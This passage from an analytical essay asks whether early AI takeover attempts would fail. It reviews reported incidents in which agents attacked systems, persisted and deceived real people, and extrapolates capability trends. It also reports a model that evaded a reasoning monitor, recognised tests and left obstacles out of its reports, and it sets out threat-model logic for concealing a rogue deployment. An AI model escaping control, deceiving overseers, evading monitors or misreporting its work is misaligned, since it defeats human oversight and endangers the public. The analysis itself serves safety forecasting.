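People who expect an early attempt to fail can point out that all of these episodes ended and none gave an agent lasting control of anything. Ordinary precautions stopped several of them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet threats, argues in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that the attack on Hugging Face was new in its speed and autonomy but not in its techniques, so familiar defences still apply. The agents also made the kinds of mistake that METR's exercises would have predicted. They misunderstood who was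 checking on them and sometimes did not know whether their targets were real.

However, the agents were more persistent and more cooperative than experts had expected. Cotra began her investigation assuming that a few agents had escaped separately. AISI had never seen a model try to manipulate real people this way, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have focused on fooling human investigators instead of an automated scorer, and that there might then have been no clear warning.

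All known episodes ended, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because discovery is usually what ends an episode, and any agent still hidden would be missing from the known cases. This does not make hidden agents likely, and METR judged that agents could not have concealed a large deployment from an active investigation, which counts against a large hidden one. But the delays of two and three months mean that a small one could have gone unnoticed for some time.

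It is just as hard to argue from these incidents that a takeover attempt would succeed. Agents that wanted a better score had no reason to keep what they had gained, so the incidents don't show whether they could have kept it. Cotra forecasts that agents will soon be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment. To do so, they would have to combine the persistence seen in July with a concern for what people would notice, and no incident so far has shown both over a long period. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's tests came closest. It considered how its behaviour looked to people and adjusted when they challenged it, but it kept this up for at most three days and did not get its code accepted.

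## How fast the weak areas are improving

AI companies replace their models every few months, and a weakness that would make a takeover attempt fail today offers protection only until a newer model lacks it. How long early attempts would remain likely to fail depends on how fast the weak areas are improving and whether they are catching up with the strong ones.

### A 2024 model and a late-2026 model

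Few tests allow a direct comparison, because most of the ones that cover the weak areas are new.

| Ability | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (50% time horizon) | 5 to 6 minutes (GPT-4o) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) |
| Overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 142 (OpenAI's o1) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Reproducing a published paper's results (CORE-Bench) | About 20% | Nearly solved |
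| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Test did not exist | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Unfamiliar interactive puzzles (ARC-AGI-3) | Test did not exist | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Ordinary computer jobs (OSWorld 2.0) | Test did not exist | 44.33% (Claude Opus 5) |
| Controlling simulated robots (*Embodied First Exam*, hard tasks) | Test did not exist | 33.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Stealth and judgement against opponents | No score | No score, but METR found agents significantly weaker here than in software |

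Only the first three rows have figures for both dates, and all three mostly measure work that is easy to check. The software horizon grew at least 160-fold in about two years. Nobody has published a rate of improvement for stealth or for judgement against opponents, which matter most to the argument that an early attempt would fail.

In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). This is only a loose comparison with 2024, because the researchers were still directing the work and supplying much of the judgement themselves.

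Some signs suggest this is changing. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, some researchers who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a few people, and having a good research idea is a different skill from outwitting an investigator.

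### How quickly a gap can close

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.50%. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% for Astra in September.

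The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test), which is the fair basis for comparing models. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a second harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. Much of the remaining weakness therefore disappeared without any change to the model.

In March, one could reasonably have put this ability near the top of a list of those that current models lacked. A score close to zero gives almost no information about how far a model is from success, since the model may be missing just one skill that every task needs. The same caution applies to METR's November test in which its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

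The speed of progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a poor guide to how fast models will improve at deceiving a suspicious colleague for six months. Developers can train a model on thousands of games because a game shows whether the player has won, but they have no comparable way to train it to sustain a deception that long.

### Competing doubling times

Long tasks are the one weak area with a well-known trend, and estimates of its speed differ by more than a factor of two. In its January update, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days among models released since 2024. The doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days, or about 7 months, for models since 2019. The UK's AISI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have all given doubling times of about 4 months.

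The newest estimate of the doubling time, roughly 3.6 months, falls within this range. It comes from METR's November update, according to a report in The Information that Faisal cites. The update added much longer tasks, so the trend seems to have continued beyond the longest tasks in the old test.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. When METR changed its set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the change raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. This uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the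 human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

The 89-day figure may also include some easy progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

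GPT-4o began in that flat stretch, and models have since left it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 113 days. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, but the figure is closer to 4 months (about 122 days) than to 89 days.

### Extending the line to a month of work

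Suppose the question is when a model will complete four-fifths of the tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 167 hours. In May 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 3.1) ≈ 5.75

Multiplying this by each doubling time gives a date.

| Doubling time | Time from May 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 17 months | October 2027 |
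| 4 months (AISI and others) | 23 months | April 2028 |
| 7 months (METR, since 2019) | 40 months | September 2029 |

METR's two doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so using them here assumes the 80% horizon grows at the same rate. The starting point matters less than the rate. If ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 applied in full, it would add or remove 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the middle rate.

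Reaching a one-month horizon would not mean that a system could take over. Many engineers can finish a month-long project, but hardly any could seize a government. METR's tasks also involve no opponents. Even without opponents, a plan that needed ten such projects to succeed, each with an independent 80% chance, would work only 11% of the time. However, a system could do serious harm well before it reached that horizon, since gaining a foothold may take only hours of work.

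### Why the line may bend

The trend would accelerate if AI made AI research much faster. METR studied this inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

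Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the evidence METR considered most useful, saying its publication could help competitors. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks that are easy to verify and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Both claims could be true if the important inputs were staff, data or something else that money buys.

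The case also rests heavily on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that one could argue from the released models alone that there was a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. That argument is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. An average over more than a year could hide a recent acceleration, but so far Anthropic's doubling has no clear counterpart at OpenAI.

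Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. If the whole field moved at twice Epoch's rate, the doubling time would fall to about two months and the one-month horizon would arrive around May 2027.

Several people have become much more alarmed since METR's report. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him but calls his timing an outlier. Most people in the field who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely a few years away. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger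 thezvi, puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

Progress could also slow. It has probably been fast recently in part because companies have put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. They can't raise that share forever. Governments or the companies themselves might also slow development deliberately.

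Forecasts of the horizon have already been both too low and too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra recalls predicting a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Soon afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and she raised her forecast to over 100. The horizon of a working week that The Information reported in November is above her first forecast and well below her second.

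### Benchmark tasks and real work

All of these extrapolations start from a benchmark, and agents do much worse on the jobs companies give them. In September, Naam's *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) used OpenAI's records of its own research tasks to estimate an 80% horizon of roughly 15 minutes, with little growth through July. In November, after OpenAI published more data, he put the horizon at 16 minutes.

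A model that starts from 16 minutes in October 2026 needs 9.3 doublings to reach a working month. It would get there in November 2029, rather than April 2028, if each doubling took four months, and in March 2032 if each took seven.

These dates assume that the time horizon on real work is growing as fast as the one on benchmarks. Naam thinks it is growing far more slowly, in which case the error in extrapolating from METR's chart grows each month. If the horizon on real work is instead lower but growing at the same rate, it lags by a fixed amount of time. That lag would be about 20 months, because the 33-fold gap Naam finds between benchmark-based estimates and OpenAI's own tasks is about five doublings at four months each.

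OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks give some support to the second reading. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same Weibull calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 37 minutes for March, compared with a little over two hours for October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, very close to METR's rate. The 80% horizon on these curves doubled every four months or a little more.

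This result is rough because it estimates performance on tasks of a few minutes from tasks of several hours, and because it compares March with October, whereas Naam covers June to October. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate. The evidence that AI performance on real work starts from a much lower level is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is improving more slowly.

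### More even, or better at everything

A model's weak areas can improve quickly without catching up with its strong ones. To tell whether a model's abilities are becoming more even, researchers would have to compare progress across them, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale makes this comparison possible. Benchmark scores can usually rank two models, but a ten-point gain may be a small improvement on one test and a large one on another.

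In OpenAI's figures, whether agents' performance became more even depends on how the gap is measured. Their success rate was 10 percentage points higher on the shorter tasks than on the longer ones in March and 11 points higher in October, so the difference grew slightly. But the ratio of the two rates fell from 1.8 to 1.3, so by that measure performance became considerably more even.

Test ceilings also distort the jaggedness index J. A model that scores 97.6% in mathematics can barely raise that score, however much better it gets. As its weaker scores rise, J will fall even if the real difference in ability is growing.

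A strong correlation between benchmarks is a reason to expect a weak area to improve as models do, but not to expect it to catch up. Naam's five-point rule shows that models with higher overall scores also tend to manage longer tasks, and combining many tests into one index makes sense only if their results tend to move together. But two abilities can be perfectly correlated while the gap between them grows. If three successive models score 20, 50 and 80 in coding, and 10, 20 and 30 in judgement, the correlation is 1, but the gap grows from 10 points to 50. These correlations also cover only the abilities that somebody has tested.

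Agents' results within one company remain very uneven. In October, OpenAI's agents answered 72% of technical questions without help, but succeeded on only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports intermediate rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for infrastructure.

A new model can be worse than earlier ones in a weak area. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely intelligent but poor at working out what its user wants, a problem he thought newer models no longer had. Most of the users whose reactions he collected were disappointed. Their complaints are not a controlled test, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company had more work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

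Models may be getting better at stealth. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi thinks monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The two models came out less than three months apart, so stealth could improve quickly, though evading a monitor in a test is much easier than staying hidden from people for months.

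Abilities seem to be rising nearly everywhere, but at very different speeds. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents struggled more to string actions together than to perform any single step. Agents still have that weakness, but it now appears on much longer tasks.

### Which ability sets the date

People who agree about all these rates can still disagree by decades about when an attempt might succeed. If every ability is necessary and none can replace another, the last one to arrive sets the date. If one strong ability can make up for all the others, the date is when that ability becomes good enough. Under the nested rule from the start, each need has several possible solutions, and

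date of the plan = the latest, over all needs, of the earliest way to meet that need

As an example with invented dates, a plan might need a foothold, concealment and working hardware, which a system could provide itself in 2026, 2032 and 2045 respectively. On the weak-link view, the plan has to wait until 2045, when the system can provide all three. If people would keep the hardware running without knowing who they were helping, the date falls to 2032, when the system can hide well enough. If a small group could also stay hidden until a successor took over the task in 2029, the date falls to 2029.

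The fastest-improving ability determines when a takeover could succeed only if it provides a way to meet every other need. Hacking can provide access to computers, but it can't make a suspicious engineer stop investigating. Skill at AI research is more likely to meet that condition, because it could speed up progress in everything else. An ability that is 12 years away at today's pace would be six years away if that pace doubled. But METR measured the doubling at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, and it may not extend to abilities nobody knows how to score.

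Someone who expects an early takeover attempt to fail should therefore watch for progress in stealth and in judgement against opponents, and would learn little from another record in mathematics. The more relevant evidence for those who expect substitution is how much AI speeds up research and whether that speedup improves the weak areas.

### Defenders improve too

A takeover attempt becomes easier only if the system's abilities grow faster than the defences against it. OpenAI argues that more capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous agents. AI is improving fastest at tasks whose results can be checked, which include finding flaws before an attacker does and reading millions of agent logs. Defenders might therefore gain more than a system whose main weakness is stealth.

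Timing could take away much of that advantage. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a system inside a developer may be ahead of every defender outside it. If defenders use models that are L months older, and horizons double every d months, the attacker's horizon is longer by a factor of

2^(L/d)

With a doubling time of four months, that factor is 2.8 for a lag of six months and 8 for a lag of a year. The developer has no such lag, but it may have to rely on the model it distrusts.

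Defenders also have to use the tools they have. Better AI could have found the weak passwords in Anthropic's cases before the Claude models guessed them, but someone would have had to ask it to check for them.
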